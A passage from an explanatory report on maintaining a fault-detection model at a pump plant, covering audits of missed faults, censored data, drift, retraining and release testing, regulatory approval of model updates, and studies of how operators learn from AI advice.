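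But this estimate rests on only three finds, so it is very uncertain. The usual 95% interval for the average number of faults such an audit would find runs from 0.62 to 8.8. If the average were 0.62, three or more faults would turn up only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 8.8, three or fewer would turn up only 2.5% of the time. Multiplied by ten, the interval runs from about 6 to 88 misses, so the plant's recall could be between about 44% and 92%. After a year of opening 19 extra pumps a week, the plant has evidence that the model misses some faults but still can't tell whether it misses many.

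The estimate also depends on how well technicians examine the audited pumps. If they recognise only 80% of the faults, the 3 they found imply about 38 misses rather than 30.

The uncertainty matters most for faults that are both rare and severe. Suppose 2 of the 30 missed faults are on pumps that carry hot solvent and could start a fire. The chance that a 10% sample includes neither is 0.9², or 81%, so the audit will probably find neither. Finding none is also only weak evidence that there are few such faults, because even if there were 28 among the unflagged pumps, the audit would miss all of them about 5% of the time.

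The plant can make better use of the same number of examinations by concentrating them where a missed fault would do the most harm. Suppose 500 of the unflagged pump-weeks belong to solvent pumps. Technicians could examine half of these and 720 of the other 9,200, for the same total of 970. The chance of overlooking both dangerous faults falls from 81% to 25%. Each fault found on a solvent pump now counts as 2 in the estimate and each fault found elsewhere as about 13, so the estimate for ordinary pumps becomes slightly less precise. If a missed fault could cause a fire, even a 25% chance is too high for an audit to serve as protection, and those pumps need an independent alarm or a fixed inspection schedule.

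### Why the sample has to be random

Reusing examinations that technicians already make on their own initiative would be cheaper, but scaling up the results would overestimate the number of faults the model missed. Suppose technicians opened 97 unflagged pumps last year because something sounded wrong, and found 12 faults. They examined 1% of the unflagged pump-weeks, so multiplying by 100 would give 1,200 misses, when the plant had only 100 faults in all. The technicians chose pumps that were likely to be faulty, and the record does not contain the sound that guided them.

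Corrections for verification bias usually assume that data are "missing at random", which means that the choice of whom to test depends only on recorded information. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, develop newer versions of the weighting method that rely on the same assumption. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) adds a condition called strict overlap, which requires every kind of case to have some real chance of examination, to obtain a single answer rather than a range. If technicians never open slow pumps, πᵢ for a slow pump is zero and no weight can make up for the missing data.

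De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the records contain everything the decision-makers knew. They propose adding cases on which experts consistently agree to the training data. If every technician would leave a certain reading alone, engineers could label it "no fault" without opening the pump. This would save effort where the technicians are right, but the model would also learn any mistake they all share. A random audit meets both conditions because the plant sets the selection probabilities and can keep them all above zero.

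Computer scientists have studied how many such checks a learner needs, which they call the apple-tasting problem. The name comes from a 1992 example by Helmbold and colleagues, retold in *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021). A worker in a packaging plant judges apples by their appearance and learns whether one is rotten only by tasting it. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), a star in the learner's history marks each missing label. Many maintenance systems have no such marker and treat an unexamined pump as healthy.

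One of Helmbold's methods, as *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) describes it, tastes an apple that the learner would otherwise skip with probability

√((m + 1) / t)

where m is the number of mistakes so far and t the number of apples tasted. With 3 mistakes in 400 tastings, the probability is 10%. With 15 mistakes it would be 20%, and with 3 mistakes in 1,600 tastings it would be 5%. A plant could adjust its audit in a similar way, opening more pumps after finding misses and fewer after a long clean run. It would have to record the probability that applied each week, because the weights depend on it. The rule also treats all mistakes alike, so it could reduce checks on solvent pumps simply because no rare fault had turned up yet.

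### When a repair hides the failure

Audits of unflagged pumps provide no feedback on the 20 bearings that technicians replaced and threw away. Clinical prediction models have a similar problem. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. When doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone and the patient's pressure holds, the model appears to have overestimated the risk. Retraining on these outcomes could then lower the predicted risk for patients like those the warnings had helped.

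Balcarcel and colleagues also describe the opposite effect. In their example, a model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a group of patients, the hospital withholds an artificial-lung treatment from anyone whose predicted chance is below 10%, and the patients die. After retraining, the model predicts a 0% chance for such patients. The two cases are illustrations, not trial results, but both have industrial counterparts. If managers stop greasing old pumps because a model predicts they will fail, the neglect will help cause the failures, and the new data will soon support the prediction.

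Balcarcel and colleagues discuss remedies including randomised trials, in which only some hospital units use the model, and models that predict the outcome under each possible treatment. They note that trials are slow, costly and sometimes unethical. Predicting the outcome under each treatment requires either trial data or strong assumptions about why doctors chose the treatments they did. A simpler measure is to record whether people acted on each prediction. At the pump plant, "flagged, repaired, no failure" and "flagged, left alone, no failure" should be separate entries, because only the second is good evidence of a false flag.

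Reliability engineers call a bearing's history censored when it ends before the bearing fails. *SurvCF(t)* (2026) notes that most real maintenance datasets contain few complete histories, and that discarding the censored ones, or treating them as failures, biases the result. According to *Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling* (2026), when a plant replaces all its machines on a fixed date, discarding censored histories makes lifetimes look too short, because long-lived machines are the most likely to still be running then. The plant then replaces machines too often.

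The paper's remedy is the Kaplan-Meier estimator. At each failure, it multiplies the estimated survival rate by the share of machines under observation that did not fail. Suppose that two of five bearings fail, at 4 and 8 months, and technicians replace the other three while they still work, at 6, 10 and 10 months. Judging by the two failures alone, no bearing would last beyond 8 months. With Kaplan-Meier, the estimated survival rate is 4/5 after the first failure. Only three bearings are still under observation at the second, so the rate falls to 4/5 × 2/3, or 53%.

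The Kaplan-Meier calculation assumes that a replaced bearing would have lasted about as long as the others still running. That is reasonable if technicians replace bearings on a fixed schedule, but not if they replace the ones the model flags, since those are probably the closest to failure. Kaplan-Meier would then overestimate how long bearings last. *Rashomon perspective for measuring uncertainty in the survival predictive maintenance models* (2025) states that survival models, which include Kaplan-Meier, avoid survival bias because they can handle censored data, but that claim is too strong for a plant that makes repairs on the model's advice.

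Early replacement also removes the most informative readings. *Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction* (2026) calculates how much information is lost for an idealised bearing whose damage grows with the cube of its age. The information in a reading depends on the square of the damage growth rate. That rate rises with the square of age, so the information rises with the fourth power. A history that covers a fraction c of the bearing's life therefore holds c⁵ of the information in a complete one. If technicians always replace bearings halfway through their lives, each history holds 0.5⁵, or about 3%, of that information, and the engineers need 32 times as many histories. The loss depends heavily on how damage develops. With 60% of life observed, the engineers need 13 times as many histories under the cubic curve, but under the paper's exponential curve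 each history still holds 96% of the information.

### Other sources of ground truth

A strip-down report, in which a workshop opens the removed part and describes its condition, recovers the label that a repair would otherwise hide. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) expects such feedback for large helicopters whose gearboxes and rotors carry vibration sensors. Under its *Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring (VHM)* (2018), the company flying the helicopter must tell the monitoring system's designer about every part it removes after an in-service failure linked to the system's alerts, and must say which workshop has the part. The designer should then investigate the cause and report back. The CAA added this process in 2012 after air accident investigators recommended it. At the pump plant, strip-down reports could correct the 20 wrong labels but would reveal none of the 30 misses,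 because those parts would not be suspected and removed.

Waiting can also reveal missed faults, since some eventually cause a breakdown. But routine servicing will remove others first, and a severe fault gets its label only by causing an accident. A breakdown also doesn't show when the fault began. Hamaide and colleagues had to choose a period before each failure to label as faulty, and tried 3, 5, 7 and 10 days. Real failures can also be too few to measure recall. *A Benchmark dataset for predictive maintenance* (Veloso et al., 2022) provides data from a train's air compressor, with the company's maintenance reports as ground truth. The reports contain three failures (two air leaks and an oil leak). A model with a true recall of only 37% would have about a 5% chance of catching all three.

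On a test rig, engineers can deliberately damage a part and see whether the system detects it. They know for certain that the part is damaged, and they don't have to wait for a failure. The CAA wants these seeded-defect tests to be the normal basis for showing what a helicopter system can detect. The CAA's *Intelligent Management of Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring Data* (2012) reports that such tests on two main gearboxes, together with experience in service, showed that the analysis could be improved, which led to new software and trials on a working fleet.

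Rigs only test defects that somebody thought of, however, and a model's recall on a rig can differ from its recall in the plant. Suppose a model detects 90% of seeded faults on fast pumps and 40% on slow ones. If 80% of the plant's real faults are on fast pumps, the model's overall recall is 80%. If only half are, it is 65%. To know the mix, the plant needs to know how many faults the model misses on each kind of pump, so it still needs the audit.

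Simulation can easily supply thousands of complete histories. The standard example is C-MAPSS, a NASA dataset of simulated aircraft engines that run until they fail. It contains no maintenance, so *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026), which used it to compare overhaul policies, had to assume the effect of an overhaul. Hamaide and colleagues add that its artificial failures may differ considerably from real ones. And because every simulated engine reaches a recorded failure, a good score on C-MAPSS is no evidence that a model can learn from a log in which technicians replaced the flagged parts and never opened the rest.

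## Drift, retraining and approval of model updates

A deployed model stays fixed while the plant around it changes. Sensors lose sensitivity with age, fitters install a different make of bearing, and managers change pump speeds or switch to a thicker liquid. Reciprocal learning can add to the drift when engineers retrain the model on labels influenced by its earlier mistakes.

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report for Britain's nuclear regulator, argues that changes in operating conditions affect trained models more than ordinary software. Engineers write ordinary software to work across the full range of conditions in its specification. A trained model fits best the conditions that were common in its data, so it can lose accuracy when a familiar condition merely becomes more frequent. According to Adelard, training on data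 concentrated on today's conditions may give a more accurate model, but one that copes less well with change than a model trained on a wider range.

### Three kinds of drift

Let x be the model's inputs, such as vibration and shaft speed, and y be whether there is a fault. Drift can change how often each input occurs (P(x)), how often faults occur (P(y)), or how likely a fault is for a given input (P(y | x)).

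If the plant starts to run more of its pumps slowly, the mix of inputs changes, but each combination of vibration and speed still means what it did before. Even so, the model can detect a smaller share of faults. If it detects 90% of faults on fast pumps and 40% on slow ones, and the slow pumps' share of all faults rises from a fifth to a half, recall falls from 80% to 65%.

A change in fault frequency affects measured performance differently. Suppose the plant finds a better supplier and bearing faults halve, from 100 a year to 50. Failing bearings produce the same readings as before, so recall stays at 70% and the model correctly flags 35 of them. It still flags about 2.3% of healthy pump-weeks, or 231. Precision drops from 23% to 13%, and the technicians may conclude that the model has deteriorated, although it separates failing bearings from sound ones as well as before.

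The relation between readings and faults changes if, for example, the new bearings have ten balls instead of eight. A pit in the outer ring causes shocks at a rate of roughly 0.4 × the number of balls × the shaft speed, so at 25 turns a second the rate rises from about 80 shocks a second to about 100. A model trained on the old bearings responds to shocks near 80 a second and may classify the new pattern as harmless noise.

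One cause can produce several kinds of drift. If an ageing vibration sensor reads 20% low, the model's inputs shrink, and a given reading now comes from a bearing in worse condition. A model that in effect flags vibration above 5 millimetres a second will then flag nothing until the true vibration exceeds 6.25. Replacing the sensor is better than retraining, which would build the sensor's error into the model.

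### Detecting drift

Changes in the inputs are the easiest to detect because engineers need no labels. They can divide the readings into bands and compare each band's recent share, pᵢ, with its share in the training data, qᵢ. A common summary is the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Suppose 70% of the training readings were low, 20% medium and 10% high, and the recent shares are 50%, 30% and 20%. The index is 0.067 + 0.041 + 0.069, or about 0.18. By a rule of thumb from credit scoring, values below 0.1 indicate little change and values above 0.25 indicate a large change. These thresholds have no special meaning for pumps, so engineers have to set their own using data from periods when they know the plant was stable.

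Fault frequency is harder to track, because the log records only the faults that someone found. Engineers can estimate it from the number of flags if they assume that recall and the false-flag rate have not changed:

fault rate = (flag rate − false-flag rate) / (recall − false-flag rate)

After the switch to better bearings, the model flags 2.66% of pump-weeks. The estimate is (2.66 − 2.32) / (70 − 2.32), or 0.5%, which is correct. But the same number of flags could have another cause, as the table shows.

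| Year | Faults | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | Missed faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 100 | 70 | 230 | 23% | 30 |
| Half as many faults, same recall | 50 | 35 | 231 | 13% | 15 |
| Same number of faults, half the recall | 100 | 35 | 230 | 13% | 65 |

The last two years look the same in the log, but in one the plant has become safer and in the other the model misses more than twice as many faults as before. Monitoring the inputs does not reliably show which has happened either. Failing pumps account for only 1% of pump-weeks, so even if all their readings moved from one band to another, the overall distribution would barely change. If each band initially held 10% of the readings, the index would be about 0.002. Input monitoring can also raise a false alarm, because a large change in the inputs does no harm if the model is equally accurate on the new mix.

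To tell the two years apart, someone has to examine unflagged pumps. A random audit of a tenth of them would find 1.5 faults on average in the safer year and 6.5 in the more dangerous one. If the plant investigates whenever the audit finds four or more faults, it will do so in about 89% of the more dangerous years and 7% of the safer ones. The audit takes a full year to provide this answer, but strip-down reports or tests with deliberately damaged parts can sometimes provide it sooner.

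Adelard advises against relying on a model's confidence values in operation, because there is little evidence of how they correspond to the chance that an output is correct. This makes them a doubtful substitute for labels. For example, the model trained on eight-ball bearings could classify a failing ten-ball bearing as sound with high confidence.

### Frozen models and continuous learning

Most engineers who retrain a model freeze its parameters between releases, as at the pump plant. In continuous learning, the running model adjusts its parameters as new data arrive. Adelard acknowledges that continuous learning lets a system adapt to slow changes and respond to operators' feedback, which makes it attractive for a reciprocal loop.

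A test applies only to the version of a model that engineers tested. If a hurried technician dismisses several correct flags on Tuesday, a continuously learning model may stop flagging that pattern on Wednesday, and nobody will have tested the changed model. To justify such a system, engineers would have to show that every change it could undergo is safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases. Adelard would restrict continuous learning to uses in which any behaviour is tolerable, for example where conventional equipment keeps the output within safe limits.

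Scheduled retraining avoids this problem but adds delay. If engineers retrain every six months and spend a month on testing, drift that begins at a random moment lasts four months on average before a new version can correct it. Monthly retraining would cut the average to six weeks. But the plant has only about eight bearing faults a month, of which the model flags six or fewer, so a monthly update would have very little new data to train on. A sensible compromise is to retrain at a fixed interval and also whenever the audits or a known equipment change justify it. After a change of bearing, the engineers may need to collect faults from a test rig, because waiting for enough natural ones would take too long.

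### How retraining can erase rare faults

A new version can lose an ability the old one had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This can happen when engineers continue training the existing model only on recent data. If those data contain no examples of a kind of fault, training does not penalize changes that make the model miss it.

Training datasets often contain no examples of rare faults. If a fault occurs once every two years on average, a six-month dataset has a 78% chance of containing no example. Retraining from scratch on the last twelve months of data helps only a little, because the chance is still 61%.

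An update can raise a model's overall score while missing severe faults that the old version found. Suppose the old version finds 70 of 100 known faults, including the only two on pumps that carry hot solvent. The new version finds 75 but misses both solvent faults. Recall has risen by five points, but a fire at the plant is now more likely. Engineers therefore need to test severe faults separately, with a rule that they must explicitly approve any release that misses a severe fault the old version found.

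To prevent a model from forgetting rare faults, engineers can keep a library of them and include it every time they retrain. Adelard suggests deliberately overrepresenting dangerous cases, for example by giving a leak-detection model more examples of each type of leak than it will meet in service. But a model trained on too many faults will overestimate how likely faults are, so engineers have to readjust the threshold. Old recordings may also come from sensors or bearings that the plant no longer uses, so engineers need to remove outdated recordings from the library and protect the rest.

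### Releasing a new version

A careful release begins with a record of what went into the new version. Adelard recommends configuration control, a system of fixed, numbered versions, for the training and test data, the algorithm, the training process and the finished model. Even the order of the training cases can significantly change the result. With a complete record, engineers can reproduce the model later and trace a new error to a batch of labels.

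Engineers then test the new version on a fixed set of reference cases, which they never use for training and whose true condition is known because the bearings were opened and inspected. Every version is tested on the same cases, so a difference in scores comes from the models. Engineers can't limit the test to the part they changed. In ordinary software they can often show that a fix in one place doesn't affect the rest, but Adelard warns that a change to training data can alter a model's behaviour in seemingly unrelated ways and will probably require complete revalidation.

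A fixed test set gradually stops resembling current plant data, so the engineers also need a second set from recent audits. If both sets come from the same source as the training data, they share its gaps, and a fault missing from all three will not affect any score. If the engineers test twenty versions and release the one with the highest score, part of its lead over the others will be due to chance.

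The next step is shadow running, in which the new version processes live data while technicians see only the old version's flags. This quickly reveals a disconnected sensor feed or a sudden jump in the number of flags, but it is a much weaker test of accuracy. The plant can expect 16 bearing faults in eight weeks, too few to compare recall reliably. Technicians would also examine only the old version's flags, so the new version's extra flags would have no labels. For a fair comparison, the plant has to send someone to check the pumps on which the two versions disagree. It should also decide beforehand what to do if only the new version flags a solvent pump, because technicians would not see the warning and a real fault could go unchecked.

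Shadow running can't show how technicians respond to the new flags, because technicians don't see those flags. To learn this, the plant needs a staged release, perhaps starting with 20 ordinary pumps looked after by one crew. Those pumps would have about ten faults in a year, so a month without a missed fault is little evidence of good recall. But a month's trial can reveal that the crew misunderstands the new flags or has no time to check them. If one technician works with both versions at once, the display should show which version produced each flag.

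Finally, the engineers need to be able to roll back to the previous version of the model. This works only if they have kept that version, its settings and the software that prepares its inputs. They should decide in advance which findings trigger a rollback and who may order one at night. Rollback is not always safe. If the plant released the new version because it had changed the pump bearings, the old version would be wrong for the new bearings.

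### When a more accurate version makes the team worse

A new version can pass all of these tests and still lead operators to make more mistakes. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues demonstrated this with a game in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). Online workers judged whether box-like objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. They could accept Marvin's answer, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or choose "compute", which gave the right answer but earned nothing.

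Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so accepting all its answers earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). To make money, players had to discover where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares. The researchers had assigned the true answers at random, so players could only learn about Marvin and could not become experts at the task itself.

After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For one group, the updated Marvin made only some of its old errors, such as those on small blue squares. For another, it made errors on objects it had previously judged correctly. The first group's results improved. The second group did worse than players who had the less accurate Marvin and no update, because they had to relearn when to trust it.

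Suppose a player has learned to accept Marvin's answers only on the 80 objects in every 100 that it gets right, which earns her $3.20. An update cuts Marvin's errors from 20 to 15, but 10 of those 15 are on objects where she trusts it. Until she notices, she earns $1.20 (70 × 4 − 10 × 16 cents). Once she has learned the new pattern, she can earn $3.40.

Bansal and colleagues measure this danger with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. Suppose the old pump model is right on 900 of 1,000 reference cases and the new one on 930, but 50 formerly right cases are now wrong. Compatibility is 850 / 900, or 94.4%. The new model fixes 80 of the old model's 100 errors and keeps 20, so it makes 70 errors, including 50 on cases where the technician has learned from experience that the model is reliable. She could not work this out from the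 accuracy scores of 90% and 93%, which are consistent with any compatibility from 92.2% to 100%.

Some new errors do more harm than others. A less demanding definition in the same paper depends on the individual user. It counts an update as compatible if it stays right wherever that user rightly trusted the old version, even if it makes new errors elsewhere. For example, new errors on slow pumps pose little danger to a technician who always checks slow pumps herself.

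Ordinary retraining does nothing to preserve compatibility. Bansal and colleagues trained models to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, first on 200 cases and then on 5,000. The larger dataset improved every model, but average compatibility ranged from 40% to 76%. A plant that adds a few hundred cases to several thousand makes a much smaller change, so its compatibility would probably be higher. Updates with small gains should still be checked for new errors, because *MUSCLE* (2024) reports that language model updates produced more newly wrong answers when the overall improvement was smaller. Two versions can have nearly equal scores but get different cases right.

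Engineers can train for compatibility by adding a term to the loss:

L_c = L + λD

D equals the ordinary loss on cases that the old version got right and zero on the others, and λ sets its weight. With λ = 2, an error on a formerly right case is penalized three times as heavily as the same error elsewhere. In the tests by Bansal and colleagues, engineers could gain some compatibility with almost no loss of accuracy, but high compatibility brought a much larger loss. *MUSCLE* likewise reduced newly wrong answers while keeping most of the update's gains. Use in a plant adds a risk that the laboratory tests did not include. The method treats the old version as right whenever it matches the recorded label, so if a technician had accepted a false flag, D would help preserve that mistake.

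The game gave players feedback after every object, whereas a technician may wait weeks to learn that an unflagged bearing was failing, so she would probably take longer to relearn. However, she can listen to the pump and recognise some errors from her own knowledge, which the players could not do.

Relying on operators to notice an update would be unwise. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, asked 252 people to find matches for historical portraits with face-recognition software that switched at random between a 2017 model and a 2021 model. After each new search, participants judged whether the model had changed. They were right 49% of the time. They thought it had changed in 57% of the cases where it had and 62% of those where it had not, perhaps because each search usually involved a different portrait.

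The newer model helped somewhat. Participants found 63% of the true matches in their search results with it, compared with 56% with the older one, while their precision stayed at about 81%. They also rated the newer model's accuracy higher without knowing which model they had used. So people can benefit from an update they don't notice, but these participants had no way to know when to revise their expectations.

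Announcing the update only partly solves the problem, because people tend to assume that it is an improvement. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had participants correct a simulated agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava on a grid. After each of five rounds of corrections, the system offered a replacement agent, which could be better or worse. Three groups saw the old and new agents side by side, one on the same grid as before, one on a random grid, and one on the grid where the agents' scores differed most. A control group received only a notice. The group that saw the grid with the largest score difference was best at recognising whether the update had helped.

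At the pump plant, engineers could show technicians the reference cases on which the two versions disagree, along with the condition of each bearing when it was opened. Thirty minutes spent on the 50 cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong should be more useful than hearing that accuracy has risen from 90% to 93%. This is a reasonable inference from the grid study, but that study used a simple game, and the procedure has not been tested with maintenance crews.

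### What regulators allow without fresh approval

When a model needs a regulator's approval, retraining raises the question of whether the new version needs approval too. The most detailed answer comes from medicine, where the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve future changes together with the original device, through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer may then make those changes without a new marketing application, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA finalizes guidance on predetermined change control plans* (2024) explains. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

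According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should describe the intended modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and implement them, and assess their impact. For example, the manufacturer of a program that reads chest X-rays could plan to retrain it on images from additional scanners, and promise to release a version only if it finds at least 90% of the tumours in a specified test set. A version that finds 88% falls outside the plan. So does a change the plan doesn't mention, and the manufacturer must then check under the ordinary rules whether that change needs a new application.

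The EU's AI Act has a similar mechanism for systems it classes as high-risk. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment against the Act's requirements. Article 43(4), which myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4* reproduces, requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn in use, it exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment. Adelard thinks engineers usually cannot justify even this limited learning in a nuclear plant.

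The European Commission's *Recital 128* page describes such learning as automatic adaptation. A frozen model that engineers retrain twice a year fits this description less well. But the Act's general definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes that the provider planned for in the first assessment, so scheduled retraining can probably be exempt too. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, published *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) while guidelines on substantial modification were still in preparation. Whether retraining counts as a substantial modification matters to plants that retrain a bought system themselves, because a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

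Article 15 also requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to take measures against any such feedback loops. A plant whose technicians label only flagged pumps would face such a loop.

These duties do not apply yet. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the postponed dates as December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and August 2, 2028 for those in products under EU safety law. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* notes that the earlier date covers critical infrastructure and was originally August 2, 2026. Whether the pump model is high-risk depends on its role. It is more clearly high-risk as a safety component in a public water or gas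 supply than as a maintenance aid in a private chemical plant.

European aviation has less settled rules. Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has so far been written for models that developers train and freeze before approval, and it has no established route for approving models that learn in flight. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes a proposed framework for systems that assist or collaborate with people, with a second proposal to follow in 2026 for the separate branches of aviation. EASA's latest draft guidance (2026), on which comments closed on August 12, extends the scope to advanced automation and to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Including reinforcement learning does not permit learning in service, since developers can freeze a model trained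 this way like any other. Changing a model still counts as a design change under the ordinary certification rules, which let approved design organisations handle minor changes themselves.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has no separate permission for AI updates. Under condition 22 of the standard site licence, the company running a nuclear site must control every modification that may affect safety and classify it by its safety significance, and ONR can require specified changes to wait for its agreement. Adelard's report, which advises ONR but does not set policy, indicates how demanding the evidence could be. The company would have to revalidate the model after any change to its training and consider changes elsewhere in the plant that make the old training and test data unsuitable. Adelard concludes that AI may be practical only in systems where very few changes are expected.

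| Field | Changes possible without fresh approval | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | Those in the authorised plan, made and tested by its method | In use |
| EU high-risk AI | Those the provider fixed and documented at the first assessment | Duties begin in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| European aviation | Minor design changes by approved organisations, with no established route for learning in service | AI rules still at the proposal stage |
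| UK nuclear sites | Those that the site's own procedures and ONR's conditions allow, according to safety significance | Licence rules in force, none specific to AI |

Advance approval works best for drift that somebody foresaw. If the pump model came under the American or European approach, its engineers could plan to retrain it every six months on new labels, with set limits for recall, compatibility and rare faults. They could even plan to add inlet pressure as an input. If they later wanted the model to also flag compressor faults, its intended purpose would change, and under Recital 128 they would have to treat it as a new system.

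## What operators learn from the model's flags

Engineers can test each new version of the pump model on reference cases before releasing it. To find out whether the technician has improved too, the plant needs a similar test for her that separates her knowledge of bearings from her knowledge of the model.

Suppose the plant keeps 100 recordings from pumps whose bearings fitters later opened. The model is right on 80 of them. In January the technician is right on 70 with the model off, and on 80 with it on because she accepts all its answers. In December she scores 88 with the model on. She may have noticed that it is usually wrong about slow pumps. If it is wrong on 12 of the 16 slow pumps, she can gain 8 points just by reversing its answer on all 16. Her score with the model off would then still be 70. If that score has risen to 85, she has learned to recognise failing bearings.

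Operators benefit from knowing when the model is wrong, but an update can make that knowledge worthless, as it did for the players in the game by Bansal and colleagues. Their knowledge of bearings stays useful after an update, but only a test with the model turned off can measure it.

### What a flag has to come with

People learn from advice when they think it through. A technician is well placed to do this if she has already judged the pump herself, can compare the model's reason with her own, and soon hears what was wrong. Without a judgement of her own, she has nothing to correct. Without the model's reason, she may discover that she was wrong but not learn what to look for next time. Until she hears the outcome, she can't tell whether she or the model made the mistake.

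Many workplaces supply none of this. At the pump plant, the flag is on the technician's work list before she has seen the pump. The screen shows "bearing fault, 0.83" with no explanation. A fitter on another shift opens the bearing and enters what he finds in a maintenance record that she has no reason to read. In the year described earlier, the model correctly flagged 70 faults, but 20 of the old bearings were scrapped unexamined. If four technicians share the remaining 50, each can learn of about one confirmed fault a month, but only if somebody tells them.

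### Advice, reasons and answers

The clearest evidence on how much each of these conditions matters comes from outside industry. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, ran three online experiments in which people judged which of two meals contained more fat, protein, fibre or carbohydrate. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat, and each fact came up in three different questions. The first tested what people already knew, the second came with some form of help, and the third tested them again with no AI.

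The AI was a simulated "Meal Assistant". It was always right, although the instructions warned that it sometimes made mistakes.

| Help with the second question | Learning score |
|---|---|
| Own answer, then "Correct" or "Not quite" | 0.14 to 0.19 |
| Own answer, then the same verdict plus the relevant fact | 0.32 to 0.35 |
| AI recommendation and the fact, then own answer | 0.21 |
| Own answer, then AI recommendation and the fact | 0.12 |
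| The fact from the AI with no recommendation, then own answer | 0.34 |

The learning score is the share of the possible improvement that a person achieved, so someone who went from 50% to 60% correct scored 0.2. A score can be above zero by luck. For example, a person who knew 70% of the answers throughout, and was asked two questions before and two after, would average about 0.08. Comparing scores with the first row is therefore more informative than comparing them with zero.

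People who saw a recommendation together with the fact behind it answered better at the time but learned no more than people who were told only whether they were right. Gajos and Mamykina had expected better results when people answered before seeing the AI's advice, but this did not increase learning either. They suggest that people may have accepted or rejected the recommendation without working through the reason, or paid less attention to optional advice than to a correction.

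People learned when the AI gave them the fact and left the decision to them, because they had to work out what the fact implied. They learned roughly as much as people who received a full correction, and a repeat of the experiment with new participants gave the same result. The table also shows that a bare "Not quite" taught people little, which is evidence against relying on outcomes alone.

At the pump plant, the screen could show that the shocks recur about 80 times a second and leave the technician to work out that this points to a pit in the outer ring. That would suit ordinary pumps better than solvent pumps, where a delayed diagnosis could be dangerous. Using the method at the plant would also go beyond the evidence, because the study's participants were lay people who typically spent six minutes on it and were tested on what they had learned almost immediately. Nobody knows how well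 the method works with an AI that makes mistakes. People who enjoy demanding thinking also gained more from the method (a score of 0.39) than others did (0.26).

### Explaining the likely mistake

Another approach keeps the recommendation but improves the explanation. Most systems list the evidence for their own answer. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations that compare the AI's answer with the one a person would probably have given.

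Participants chose the best of seven forms of exercise for fictional people, such as Natalie, a retired woman of 62 who wanted stronger muscles and more flexibility. The researchers trained one model on an expert's choices and another on lay people's unaided choices. The lay model predicted that people would choose resistance training for Natalie, while the expert model suggested pilates. Software compared the two exercises on intensity, goals and preferences, and a language model turned the differences into a short explanation that resistance training may build more muscle but pilates does more for flexibility.

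The 628 participants did five tasks alone, then 14 with their assigned form of help, then five more alone. The AI was right on 71% of the middle tasks. The researchers measured learning by participants' scores on the last five tasks, adjusted for how well they had done at the start.

| Help during the 14 middle tasks | Correct afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% |
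| Comparison with a randomly chosen exercise | 41% |
| Own choice first, then comparison with it | 43% |
| Comparison with the predicted human choice | 47% |

The difference between 47% and 39% was statistically significant, but on a five-question test it is less than half a question. People who chose first and then saw a comparison did better than those who had no AI, but not reliably better than those with ordinary explanations. Together with the meal experiments, this suggests that judging before seeing the AI's output helps modestly at best. A plant may still want to ask operators for their judgement first, since it gives the engineers a label that the flag did not influence.

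The comparisons did not make participants less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong. Participants followed its errors 58% of the time with either kind of explanation. How competent they felt was also unrelated to how much they had learned, so surveying technicians' confidence would be a poor substitute for testing them without the AI.

For bearings, such an explanation might read: "This sounds like cavitation, but cavitation noise has no fixed rhythm, and these shocks recur 80 times a second." To predict which mistake a technician is likely to make, the engineers would need a record of unaided diagnoses. They could collect one by having technicians enter a diagnosis before the flag appears.

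### Scores with the AI on and off

Studies of AI in training often report better performance without testing anyone unaided. *Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025) is a medical example. Eight radiology residents, four in their first year and four in their third, rated lung damage from COVID-19 on chest X-rays, using a scale from 0 to 18. They rated 50 images without AI, 50 with AI available at the click of a button, and 50 with the AI's ratings on screen from the start. When they had the button, they asked for the AI's ratings 70% of the time.

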